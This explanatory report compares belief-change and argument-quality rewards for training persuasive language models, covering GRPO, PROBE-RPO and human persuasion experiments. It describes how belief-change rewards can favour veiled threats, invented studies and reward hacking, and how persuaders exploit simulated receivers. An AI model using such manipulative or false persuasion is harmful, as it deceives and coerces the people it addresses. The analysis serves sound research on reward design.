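# Rewarding argument quality or rewarding belief change when training persuasive language models

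## What each reward scores

A large language model writes text one fragment (a token) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities it computes from the text so far. Developers train some of these models to persuade. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) lists price negotiation, appeals for charitable giving and encouragement to join wellness programmes among the current uses. The model being trained is the persuader. The receiver is the person it tries to persuade or, commonly during training, a second language model playing a person.

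A developer training a persuasive language model can reward each attempt for belief change or for argument quality. To score belief change, the developer measures the receiver's agreement with a statement before and after the exchange. To score argument quality, a judge rates the argument's evidence, accuracy and soundness of inference, regardless of whether it changed anyone's mind. The same message can score differently on the two measures, and training will gradually shift the model towards messages that score well on the one used as the reward.

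### How a reward changes a model

In reinforcement learning, the trainer gives the model a prompt, such as an instruction to persuade a reader that a city should lower its speed limits. The model draws its tokens at random, so it can write several different answers to the same prompt. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number, and an optimiser then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in better-scored answers slightly more probable and those in worse-scored answers slightly less. The trainer repeats this over many prompts. The scores alone determine which answers become more probable, so the trainer never has to show the model a good argument.

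Most of the persuasion studies use one version of this procedure, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. GRPO compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt:

advantage = (answer's score − group's mean score) ÷ group's standard deviation

Training makes every token of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Proximal policy optimisation, an older method, needs a second model of similar size to estimate how good an average answer would be. GRPO uses the group's own average instead, which saves memory and computation. To keep training stable, GRPO limits how far one update can shift the probabilities and penalises the model for moving away from a reference copy. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers for each question, and *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process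 Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sampled four conversations for each scenario.

In GRPO, only differences in reward within a group count. A decent answer gets a negative advantage if the others scored higher. If all the answers in a group score the same, the model learns nothing from that group. Liu and colleagues found that this happened in a growing share of groups when they rewarded only the end result of each conversation.

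### The two rewards

A belief-change reward is the receiver's final belief minus its initial belief. In Wei and colleagues' version, the persuader plays a prosecutor in historical criminal trials from London's Old Bailey, and the receiver, a language model playing a juror, reports a probability of conviction after each of three rounds. The starting probability is 0.5 for a neutral juror and 0.1 for a stubborn one. The reward is the probability after round three minus the starting probability, plus a small bonus for answers in the required format.

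In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025), the receiver chooses a stance on a claim. Stances closer to the persuader's position have higher values. The reward is the value of the chosen stance minus the value the persuader could have expected from the receiver's prior belief. In both designs, the message affects the reward only through what the receiver does next.

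If every conversation in a GRPO group starts from the same belief, subtracting that initial belief lowers all the scores equally, so it cancels out when GRPO compares each score with the group's mean. The subtraction is useful for comparing receivers who started from different beliefs.

A quality reward needs only the prompt and the text. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a common form, in which a judge marks each criterion in a weighted list (a rubric) as met or not met, and the reward is the normalised weighted total. The judge may be a person or a model. The rest of the training procedure can stay the same; *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) notes that developers often substitute rubric scores directly for another reward.

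*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses three established dimensions of quality. Cogency is whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion. Reasonableness is whether the argument helps to resolve a disagreement, including how it deals with counter-arguments. Effectiveness is whether the argument can persuade its target, including through emotional appeal and the speaker's credibility. A rubric that includes effectiveness rewards a judge's prediction of belief change, so in this report a quality reward leaves effectiveness out. It also adds a check on the facts.

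Not every score based on a text rewards argument quality. *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (2025) trains an agent that negotiates room prices with hotels on behalf of a travel platform. Its judge deducts five points if the agent keeps pressing on price when the hotel's representative is upset, or fails to press when the representative is calm. This score depends only on the dialogue, but it measures manners and persistence, so an agent could score well while inventing an offer from a competitor.

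### Three messages, two rankings

This example and its numbers are invented. A city proposes a limit of 30 km/h on residential streets. A reader rates her agreement with it at 40 out of 100. The persuader writes three messages, and each goes to an identical copy of this reader.

Message A makes three claims about collisions on comparable streets and names a source for each. All three are accurate. Message B makes twelve claims in quick succession. Eight are accurate and four are false, including one that cites a hospital study that does not exist. Message C says that the council keeps a list of objectors and that people in this neighbourhood have long memories. It gives no reason to think the limit is a good idea. Suppose the list is real, so C contains no false statements and the judge gives it a few points for that.

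| Message | Belief change | Advantage under a belief-change reward | Quality score (0 to 1) | Advantage under a quality reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: three verified claims | +6 | −1.34 | 0.9 | +1.36 |
| B: twelve claims, four false | +12 | +0.27 | 0.4 | −0.34 |
| C: veiled threat | +15 | +1.07 | 0.2 | −1.02 |

The two rewards rank the three messages in opposite orders. Under the belief-change reward, GRPO makes the threat more likely and the honest message less likely. The honest message did move the reader in the desired direction, but by less than the group's average of 11 points, so its advantage is negative. Under the quality reward, training reinforces only the honest message.

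A real reader might resent the threat and hold her original view more firmly. If C had lowered her agreement by five points, the belief-change reward would have discouraged it too, but only because it failed. The same reward would still favour a threat that worked on the next reader. The result also depends on what the persuader writes, since a model that never produces a threat cannot be rewarded for one. Wei and colleagues make the general point that a reward for belief change alone lets training favour whichever high-scoring behaviours are easiest to find.

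### Two meanings of "process reward"

Papers on persuasion often call their rewards "outcome" or "process" rewards. These terms come from work on mathematical reasoning and have since gained a second meaning.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first thorough comparison of outcome-based feedback, which supervises the final answer, and process-based feedback, which supervises each step of the reasoning. For the process-based feedback, human annotators read a solution and marked the first step with a major mistake. This feedback differed from an answer check both in coming at every step and in assessing whether the step was right.

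Some later definitions specify only when rewards are given. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) defines process supervision as rewards at each step and outcome supervision as a single cumulative reward for the whole sequence. That definition is enough for the paper's theory, but it leaves open what the reward at each step measures.

Uesato and colleagues point out that a person who rates an intermediate step may be judging the step itself or deferring to an evaluation of what it led to. One of their reward models (a model that predicts a reward from text) is an example of the second case. They trained it only on final answers, but after every step it estimated the chance of eventually reaching the right answer and gave that as the score.

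Liu and colleagues question a simulated receiver after each turn, without the persuader seeing this, and reward the persuader for the change in belief since the previous turn. They call this a process reward. If belief rises from 0.2 to 0.5, falls to 0.4 and ends at 0.7, the per-turn rewards are +0.3, −0.1 and +0.3. These add up to 0.5, the final belief minus the initial one. (The published formula halves each change, which only alters the scale.) Rewarding each turn helps with credit assignment, since a message no longer benefits from earlier gains. But the persuader is still rewarded for belief change, whatever produced it.

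*SocialRL* (2026), which trains models for social conversation, uses "process reward" differently. Its reward model writes two to four pass-or-fail criteria for each of six dimensions, such as coherence and attention to the relationship, and applies them to the latest utterance. The last turn also receives a separate reward for final success. Liu and colleagues describe a judge that scores each utterance as the dominant approach to frequent feedback in multi-turn dialogue, so this is probably the usual meaning of "process reward" in this literature. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) makes the distinction between utterance rewards and outcome rewards less clear, because it starts from a score for the whole conversation, has a language model divide it among the utterances, and adds scores for maintaining the relationship and seeking knowledge.

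It helps to ask separately what the reward scores and when it arrives.

| What the reward scores | After each turn | Once, at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver | Change in belief since the previous turn (Liu and colleagues) | Final belief minus initial belief (Wei and colleagues), or the equivalent for stances (Cheng and You) |
| The argument or message | A judge's marks on the latest message (*SocialRL*, *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*) | A rubric score for the complete response (*MetaRubric*), or a judge's score for strategy over the whole transcript (Liu and colleagues) |

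Several of the examples in the bottom row score tact or strategy, whereas a quality reward in the same cells would score evidence, accuracy and inference. For a persuader, the important difference is between the rows. Moving from right to left along the top row changes how quickly the model learns and which message gets the credit, but message C from the invented example would score equally well in either cell.

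### Why the comparison with mathematics breaks down

Results from mathematics look encouraging for scoring reasoning rather than final answers. Uesato and colleagues compared two models on grade-school word problems, one trained only on whether its final answers were right and the other trained to imitate human worked solutions. The two made final-answer errors at nearly the same rate, 23.5% and 22.3%. But among the problems answered correctly, the first model's reasoning contained at least one faulty step 19.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the second.

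Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, moved to harder problems and collected about 800,000 human labels on individual solution steps. They trained reward models to pick the best of many sampled solutions, and did not train the solver with reinforcement learning. The reward model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it reached 72.9%, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers.

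Argument quality is reasonably comparable to the steps in these experiments, but belief change is not comparable to the answer, because the outcome in these experiments is a match with an answer already known to be right. A solver may reach that answer by bad reasoning, and Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that automatic grading passes such solutions, but the answer is still correct. *VeriGate* (2026) describes outcome rewards in mathematics as attractive because they are reliable and hard to cheat as long as the checker is trustworthy.

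A reward for belief change is the same whether the receiver's new belief is true or false. Cheng and You build this into their formula, in which the value of each stance to the persuader does not depend on the true state of the world. This is a fair model of an advocate's interests, but it means that a high reward is evidence only of influence.

Bad steps also have different effects in the two fields. In mathematics a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong, so rewarding right answers indirectly rewards right steps. Uesato and colleagues found a sign of this in the reward model they had trained only on final answers, whose predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time but with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same effect to strengthen a model's checking of steps by training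 it to predict only whether a solution will prove correct. The argument for this method assumes that the validity of the steps determines the outcome.

That assumption fails for persuasion, as the four false claims in message B suggest. Uesato and colleagues warned in 2022 that their results might not carry over to fields where bad conduct improves the score, such as when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction. They also discuss tampering, where a system corrupts its own feedback to get a better rating. Tampering is hard to distinguish from legitimate work in persuasion because the model's job is to change the beliefs that the belief-change reward measures, whereas a model solving word problems has no access to the answer key.

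Bayesian persuasion, the theory that Cheng and You start from, describes a receiver who knows how the persuader selects its messages and discounts them accordingly. Averaged over the possible states of the world, such a receiver's belief is the same after the message as before it. So if a persuader raises belief on average over many cases, its receivers either started out too sceptical or did not discount its messages enough. A reward for belief change gives similar scores for informing the first group and misleading the second.

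A more practical fix is to train only on statements already known to be true, so that any increase in belief also makes that belief more accurate. The persuader can still support a true statement with a made-up study, which is like reaching a right answer through wrong steps. This fix also doesn't help with policy questions, such as what the speed limit should be, because they have no answer key.

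Scoring the argument can also go wrong. *VeriGate* cautions that a learned model which scores steps can be biased, badly calibrated and open to gaming, and a judge of arguments is usually a learned model too. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that outside mathematics the correctness of a single action is often unclear, so developers must estimate it from eventual results. This is less of a problem for the factual part of an argument, because a judge with access to the source can check a claim about collisions on comparable streets whether or not any reader believed it. Uesato and colleagues suggest using outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. Belief change is at best a reliable measure of influence, and it is an incomplete measure of argument quality.

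## Building a reward from measured belief change

Sometimes a developer wants a model to change people's beliefs. Suppose a health service wants people to stop believing that a certain vaccine causes infertility. The facts are not in dispute, and an accurate, well-sourced argument has failed if every reader still believes the claim as strongly as before. A belief-change reward measures success at this task directly, whereas a quality reward measures argument quality, which the developer hopes will lead to belief change. Before using a belief-change reward, the developer has to settle which belief is true.

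A belief-change reward also needs no theory of what makes an argument good, which is an advantage because such theories can be wrong about what persuades people. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) describes three experiments in which language models tried to change British adults' views on political issues. The researchers told the models to use various strategies from research on political persuasion. Two of these changed opinions less than the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible: moral reframing, which ties the issue to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing. Human canvassers may do better with both, but a rubric based on that research would have rewarded these models for becoming less persuasive.

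### The question and the control group

The developer first has to decide what to ask the receiver. Hackenburg and colleagues asked each participant to rate, from 0 to 100, how far they supported a policy, whether it was a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. They reversed the second score, which limits how much a person can raise the total by agreeing with everything. Participants answered the three questions again straight after the conversation.

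Receivers' initial beliefs must also leave room for an increase, since someone who starts at 95 can rise by at most five points. For the first round of conversations, the researchers therefore chose ten issues with moderate public support. Across the conditions they tested, the average effect was 9.4 points for all participants and 15.2 points for those who had initially disagreed with the stance. A persuader could therefore earn a higher average reward just by talking to more people who initially disagree, so a fair comparison gives every persuader the same mix of receivers.

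A person's answers can change for reasons unrelated to the persuader. Answering a question once may prompt someone to think harder about it, and people who first give an extreme answer tend to give a less extreme one the second time. Researchers can measure these changes with a control group. In the later experiments, control participants talked to GPT-4o about a non-political subject, such as dogs or working from home. The researchers defined the persuasive effect as the treatment group's average final opinion minus the control group's, adjusted for initial opinions. All their effects below are calculated this way and given in points on the 100-point scale.

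A control group gives only an average, but training needs a number for each conversation. Nobody can observe how a particular person would have answered without the conversation. One solution is to predict that answer. To find unusually persuasive conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicted each person's final opinion from the initial opinion, the issue and the person's characteristics. They then ranked conversations by how far the actual opinion exceeded the prediction. In GRPO, any drift that affects a whole group equally cancels out, just as a shared initial belief does.

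The developer also needs a rule for people who leave before the second set of questions. If the reward ignores them, a persuader can improve its score by driving away the people it fails to convince. In these experiments, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after being assigned to a condition, and the rate differed somewhat between conditions. The researchers repeated their analyses with each missing final answer set to the participant's initial answer, and the main results held. The same rule works for a reward, which would then count a missing answer as no change.

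### People or simulated receivers

The persuasive conversations in these experiments lasted nine minutes on average, so the 56,283 that the researchers later used to train a reward model took about 8,400 hours of people's time.

Human receivers' beliefs also cannot be reset between conversations. Liu and colleagues ran 64 conversations for each update of their persuader, four for each of 16 scenarios, and the four had to begin from the same state for the comparison to be fair. A program can reset a simulated receiver any number of times, but a person who has already argued about speed limits will come to the second conversation with different beliefs, and will notice if someone interrupts every few minutes to ask how convinced they are.

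A developer can avoid some of this by measuring people's belief change once and training a reward model on the results, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. The reward model then predicts how persuasive a new message would be without testing it on anyone.

### The reward model of Hackenburg and colleagues

The 56,283 conversations came from the first of the three experiments. The main text describes them as conversations with GPT-4o, but according to the supplement they were all the conversations from that experiment, in which participants talked to 13 models. The researchers cut each conversation into partial ones (the first turn, the first two turns and so on) and trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict from each partial conversation how persuasive the whole one would be.

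They also trained it to predict the person's next reply, whether the person had given the latest message a thumbs up, and how the person would later rate the conversation. These extra tasks were meant to prevent overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and predicts new ones poorly. For about half of the conversations, the training data also included the person's initial views and demographic details.

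In the second experiment, the persuader wrote 12 candidate replies at each turn. The reward model scored all of them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. This procedure is called best-of-k selection, where k is the number of candidates. The third experiment used 20 candidates. The persuader's parameters stayed the same throughout.

The researchers compared it with imitation. They excluded conversations from the weakest models, took the top quarter of the rest by the ranking described above, and trained the persuader to write text like that in 9,270 of them.

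| Method | Persuaders | Change in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 12, chosen by the reward model | Llama 3.1, 8 and 405 billion parameters | +2.32 (p < .001) |
| Imitation of persuasive conversations | The same | +0.26 (p = .230) |
| Best of 12 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 | −0.08 (p = .864) |
| Best of 20 | Two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Grok 3 | +0.80 (p < .001) |

The reward model added 2.32 points to the Llama models' baseline effect of 7.3, increasing persuasion by almost a third. In the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, the smaller Llama model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Selection also slightly increased the number of factual claims and slightly reduced their accuracy.

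The two experiments with commercial models averaged a gain of 0.63 points, on a baseline of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies to a given message may be more alike, which would leave the reward model less to choose from. If the scores of candidate replies follow a normal distribution, the best of 12 is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above. Increasing the candidates from 12 to 20 therefore adds little, whereas halving the spread of the scores would halve the gain.

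The failure of imitation is harder to explain. One conversation with one person is a noisy test of persuasiveness, and many conversations in the top quarter probably ranked there because the person was easy to persuade that day. Imitation also copies the whole conversation, including the parts that had no effect. Selecting replies with a reward model reduces both problems, since the model averages over thousands of people and scores each reply separately.

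### How hard best-of-k selection pushes

Selection can only use replies that the original model would have written. With 12 candidates, no reply can become more than 12 times as likely as before. Suppose the model invents a study in 1% of its replies. The chance that at least one of 12 candidates contains an invented study is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%, so even a reward model that always scored invented studies highest could not push the rate above that at that turn.

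A more general measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely the chosen replies have become. Let F be the share of the original model's replies that score below a given reply. For a reply to win, the other k − 1 candidates must all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by k × F^(k−1). The logarithm of this factor is ln k + (k − 1) ln F, and among winning replies the average of ln F is −1/k. The divergence is therefore

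ln k − (k − 1) ÷ k

Selecting the best of 12 candidate replies produces a KL divergence from the original model of at most about 1.57 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and selecting the best of 20 produces at most about 2.05. Ties and repeated replies can only lower these figures. The divergences add up over a conversation, so seven turns of best-of-12 selection allow up to 11 nats in total. The candidates at every turn still come from the same unchanged model.

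Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling. Each update starts from the model that the last update produced, so a tactic that appears in 1% of replies at first can end up in most of them. A penalty for moving away from the reference copy discourages this but doesn't rule it out. The gain of 2.32 points, measured on real people, thus came from mild pressure. Stronger pressure with the same reward model might persuade people more, or it might lead to messages that the reward model overrates. Hackenburg and colleagues did not train a persuader by reinforcement learning, but they regard their result as a likely lower bound because the reward model only chose among replies written under the same strategy instruction.

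Best-of-12 selection, however, takes more compute in use, because the persuader has to write and score 12 replies for every one it sends, whereas a weight update only has to be done once.

### What remains after a month

A health service would want people to keep disbelieving the rumour. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first experiment a month later and repeated the questions. The table covers people who answered both times.

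| | Effect straight after (points) | Effect a month later (points) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first conversation | 8.80 | 3.17 | 36% |
| GPT-4o, second conversation | 8.99 | 3.75 | 42% |
| A single 200-word message by GPT-4o | 6.05 | 3.00 | 50% |

More than a third of the effect lasted a month, which is substantial for a conversation of a few minutes. The bottom row, which has received less attention, shows that a conversation was clearly more persuasive than a written message straight afterwards. A month later the two were almost level, and the narrowing of the gap was statistically significant (p = .019). A reward based on answers given straight after the exchange would strongly favour conversation here, while one based on answers given a month later would barely distinguish the two.

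A developer could avoid waiting a month between training updates by training a reward model on the later answers. This would require many more participants, because the effects are smaller and some people never reply. The follow-up included no persuader that used the reward model, so it is unknown whether the extra 2.32 points would fade at the same rate.

### PROBE-RPO

Liu and colleagues measured belief change directly in a simulated receiver and used it to update the persuader's weights. Their method, PROBE-RPO, trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model against a receiver that is a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with fixed weights. Each scenario gives the receiver a hidden profile with its own reasons for resisting. In one, a hospital's chief medical officer must persuade a senior doctor to give up a treatment protocol he helped pioneer. The conversation can end in acceptance, conditional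 acceptance, rejection or no decision.

After each reply from the receiver, the program copies the conversation, adds a yes-or-no question, and reads off the probabilities that the receiver's next word would be "yes" or "no". It then discards the copy. There are three such questions, or probes. They ask whether the persuader has shown real understanding of the receiver's worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the receiver feels more open to the proposal than before. The calculation is:

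probe score = P(yes) − P(no)

belief Bₜ = average of the three probe scores after turn t

per-turn reward rₜ = (Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁) ÷ 2

A terminal reward comes at the end: +3 for acceptance, +1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection. To this a judge model adds between −2 and +2 for strategy, such as asking about concerns early on and changing approach after a rebuff. The total is

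R = terminal reward + λ × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

where T is the last turn and λ is the weight on the per-turn rewards. Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.5. Because the per-turn rewards add up to half the total change in belief, their sum always lies between −1 and +1, and a persuader gains nothing by dragging a conversation out.

At this weight, the per-turn reward contributes at most half a point, while the terminal reward can range from −5 to +5. The per-turn reward improves credit assignment and also helps when all four conversations in a group end with the same terminal reward. Such ties occurred in 21% of groups without the per-turn reward and about 10% with it. In 83% of the ties that occurred with it, the per-turn rewards still provided a usable difference.

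The researchers tested the results on 120 new scenarios. The percentages show how the conversations ended.

| Reward used in training | Accepted | Accepted on a condition | No decision | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 5.0 | 25.0 | 65.8 | 4.2 |
| Per-turn reward only | 19.2 | 37.5 | 35.8 | 7.5 |
| Outcome only | 24.2 | 18.3 | 49.2 | 8.3 |
| Outcome and strategy score | 35.8 | 20.8 | 39.2 | 4.2 |
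| All three (PROBE-RPO) | 52.5 | 20.8 | 17.5 | 9.2 |

The per-turn term raised full acceptance from 35.8% to 52.5%, mostly by turning undecided conversations into decisions. Rejections rose as well.

With λ doubled to 1, acceptance fell to 25.0% at the same point in training, and the best version from that run reached only 30.0%. That version moved the receiver's measured belief just as far as PROBE-RPO did, but only 38.5% of its conversations that ended with a high belief score led to full acceptance, compared with 67.0% for PROBE-RPO. The probes barely distinguish a receiver who accepts from one who accepts on a condition, because both have become more open. Liu and colleagues also found that asking about the receiver's concerns was the best move for raising the probe scores but had no significant effect on acceptance. Spelling out who would do what by when was the best move for acceptance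 and the worst for raising the scores. The heavier weight therefore trained the persuader towards conversations that raised the probe scores but ended without a commitment.

Acceptance during training was highest with λ at 1, so a developer who picked the weight by training acceptance would have chosen the worst of the three settings. Each setting had only one training run, and with 120 scenarios the difference between 30.0% and 35.8% could easily be chance. The drop from 52.5% is probably too large to come from scenario sampling.

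The probes also fall short of measuring belief. Two of the three measure the receiver's opinion of the persuader, and none measures whether the receiver thinks a claim is true. An agreeable persuader with a bad proposal could score well on those two.

### Whether simulated receivers change their minds as people do

Liu and colleagues tested PROBE-RPO only in conversations between language models, not with people, and did not check the receivers' profiles against human judgement. To check that the persuader had not merely learned the quirks of the Qwen3 model it trained against, they also tested it on two other receiver models. On 60 of the scenarios, it won full acceptance from 51.7% of receivers played by the Qwen3 model, 75.0% of those played by GPT-5.6 Luna, and 45.0% of those played by Claude Haiku 4.5. It did better than the untrained persuaders in the comparison against all three models.

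Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, compared models with people on arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and mark the replies that change their view. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the user's view. They then asked eight models to play the user and say whether each reply had changed their mind.

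The models were right between 54% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.079 (GPT-4o mini) and 0.178 (GPT-5.5), which by convention counts as slight agreement. Some models accepted too few replies and others too many. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for example, accepted about three-quarters of the replies that had not persuaded the real user.

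These figures probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are. Another person in the user's place would not always react the same way, and some users may have shifted a little without marking the reply. The test also covers single replies, while PROBE-RPO's receivers hold whole conversations and have much more detailed profiles.

A receiver that is uniformly too stubborn or too receptive need not harm training, because GRPO only compares conversations within a group. It is a more serious problem if the receiver is persuaded by different arguments than people are. Chen and colleagues found that longer replies and replies with links were more likely to persuade both people and models. But replies that introduced material absent from the original post were more likely to persuade people and less likely to persuade models. The models also gave less weight than people did to emotional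 appeals and more to signs of credibility. A persuader trained on such receivers would learn to stay close to what the receiver had already said and to display credentials, and longer training would strengthen both tendencies.

The eight models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people. This weakens the evidence from PROBE-RPO's tests on other receivers. A persuader that learned to exploit a tendency shared by language models would also do well against GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, but might still fail with people.

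The reward model of Hackenburg and colleagues is also a language model, but it was trained on people's recorded changes of opinion, and its choices made the Llama persuaders more persuasive to new participants. That is much better evidence than a simulated receiver's own reports. A developer whose training method requires replays, and so needs a simulated receiver, can at least test it first on recorded human conversations and compare its belief changes with the participants'. The comparison should cover different kinds of argument separately, since a receiver can match people's average change and still respond most to the wrong messages.

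## Why more persuasive models make more claims and less accurate ones

When Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model to choose the Llama models' replies, the conversations became more persuasive and contained more factual claims, but a smaller share of those claims was accurate. The same pattern appeared in several other parts of the experiments. The reason matters for designing a belief-change reward. If false claims persuade people better than true ones, such a reward will directly favour falsehood, and preventing this will make the model less persuasive. But if making many claims helps models persuade, and they get more of them wrong as the number grows, it may be possible to remove the false ones with little loss of persuasiveness.

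### Counting and checking claims

The researchers measured information density (the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation) and accuracy rate (the share of those claims that are accurate). GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from the persuaders' messages in more than 91,000 conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Claims that scored above 50 counted as accurate, and 81% of the claims did.

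To test this procedure, two professional fact-checkers checked 198 of the messages by hand. Their claim counts correlated with GPT-4o's at r = 0.87, and their accuracy scores at r = 0.84. This is good agreement, but the correlation would be just as high if GPT-4o scored every message ten points too high. The researchers also picked messages that ranged evenly from very inaccurate to very accurate, which tends to raise a correlation. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so it is unclear how well GPT-4o's fact-checking worked on models that made more doubtful claims. Comparisons between conditions are probably more reliable than the absolute rates, since an error that affects every condition equally cancels out.

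### Persuasion and the number of claims

Each persuader received one of eight prompts. The prompt to concentrate on facts and evidence produced the most claims and was the most persuasive, with an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim per conversation was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38).

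This figure may differ from the effect of adding one claim, because the researchers randomised the prompts and not the claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence changes the kind of argument as well as the number of facts. Selection by the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation for the Llama models. At 0.30 points each, these would account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of the actual gain of 2.32. The reward model must also have selected for other things, such as better-chosen claims or tactics that involve no facts.

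Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how well information density explained differences in persuasion across all their conditions. They predicted each condition's density from its model, prompt, training and use of personal information, then used the predicted densities to predict persuasion. Density explained 44% of the variation that the conditions could account for, and 75% among the commercial models. These are still correlations. For example, larger models were more persuasive than smaller ones with the same later training, but they may argue better as well as make more claims.

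### Slowing AI down to human speed

A later set of experiments changed the amount of information more directly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid people to change strangers' political opinions in typed conversations, and compared them with AI models instructed to argue with information. The models beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves.

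The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took around 95 seconds, while the AI models wrote 294 words in less than a second. In the second experiment, the researchers limited the AI models to the debaters' message length and speed in some conversations. In those conversations, the number of claims fell from about 37 to about 12. Even after the debaters had practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, the unrestricted models beat them by 4.1 points. The restricted models tied with them (difference 0.0, 95% interval −1.7 to +1.6).

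Participants rated the slowed-down models about 12 points lower out of 100 on both strength of argument and how much they had learned from the conversation, but only 7 points lower on how well the other party understood them. This fits the idea that the models' advantage came more from information than from rapport.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This relationship implies diminishing returns, so going from 5 claims to 10 brings the same gain as going from 20 to 40.

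Still, the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of around 4.6. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. The restriction also changed length, speed and information density together, and a person who receives 294 words at once may have less chance to think of objections.

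The effects of these conversations mostly faded. Five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment on behaviour, Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation achieves, got people to give 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than professional canvassers did. About four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

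### What made the claims less accurate

The earlier experiments provide three kinds of evidence that accuracy falls as persuasion rises. The table also includes imitation of persuasive conversations, which had a different result.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accuracy rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model chooses the Llama models' replies | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 receives the prompt to use information | +2.29 (average for all models) | −16 (78% to 62%) |
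| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o replaces the August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| The Llama models imitate persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |

Selection by the reward model provides the best evidence about belief-change rewards, because the model chose which replies people saw solely by predicted persuasiveness. This selection had the smallest effect on accuracy, but picking the best of 12 replies applies only mild pressure toward persuasiveness, and these experiments do not show how far accuracy would fall under reinforcement learning.

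The information prompt told the persuader to present plenty of high-quality facts and evidence. Accuracy fell even though no reward was involved. GPT-4.5's accuracy also fell, from 70% to 56% in the second experiment and from 82% to 72% in the third. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o lost less. So for some models, asking for more facts is enough to reduce accuracy, and a reward that leads a model to make more claims could plausibly do the same.

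The comparison of the two GPT-4o versions provides the least evidence about persuasion rewards, although the drop in accuracy is large. OpenAI trained both versions, and outsiders do not know what it changed between them. The newer version is more persuasive and less accurate, but both differences could be side effects of training for some other purpose, such as making the model more pleasant to talk to.

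Training the Llama models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate but not noticeably more persuasive. The training set left out the weakest models' conversations, so the Llama models were probably copying text by more knowledgeable persuaders. The result also suggests that the successful conversations were not unusually inaccurate compared with what the Llama models wrote on their own.

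Model size is another exception. Hackenburg and colleagues gave a range of open models the same conversational training, and the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Accuracy fell when a prompt or a selection method made a given model more persuasive, but a more capable model could improve on both. The University of Oxford's press summary of the research, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, is therefore too general when it says that the more persuasive a model is, the less accurate its information tends to be.

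### How many false claims a person reads

The number of false claims a person sees depends on how many claims the model makes and what share of them are inaccurate. To find out what a persuader designed for maximum effect would do, the researchers used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations whose conditions predicted the most persuasion. These had an average effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conditions. Multiplying the number of claims by the share that were inaccurate gives the following approximate totals of inaccurate claims per conversation.

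| | Claims | Share inaccurate | False claims | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average condition | 5.6 | 16.0% | 0.9 | 4.7 |
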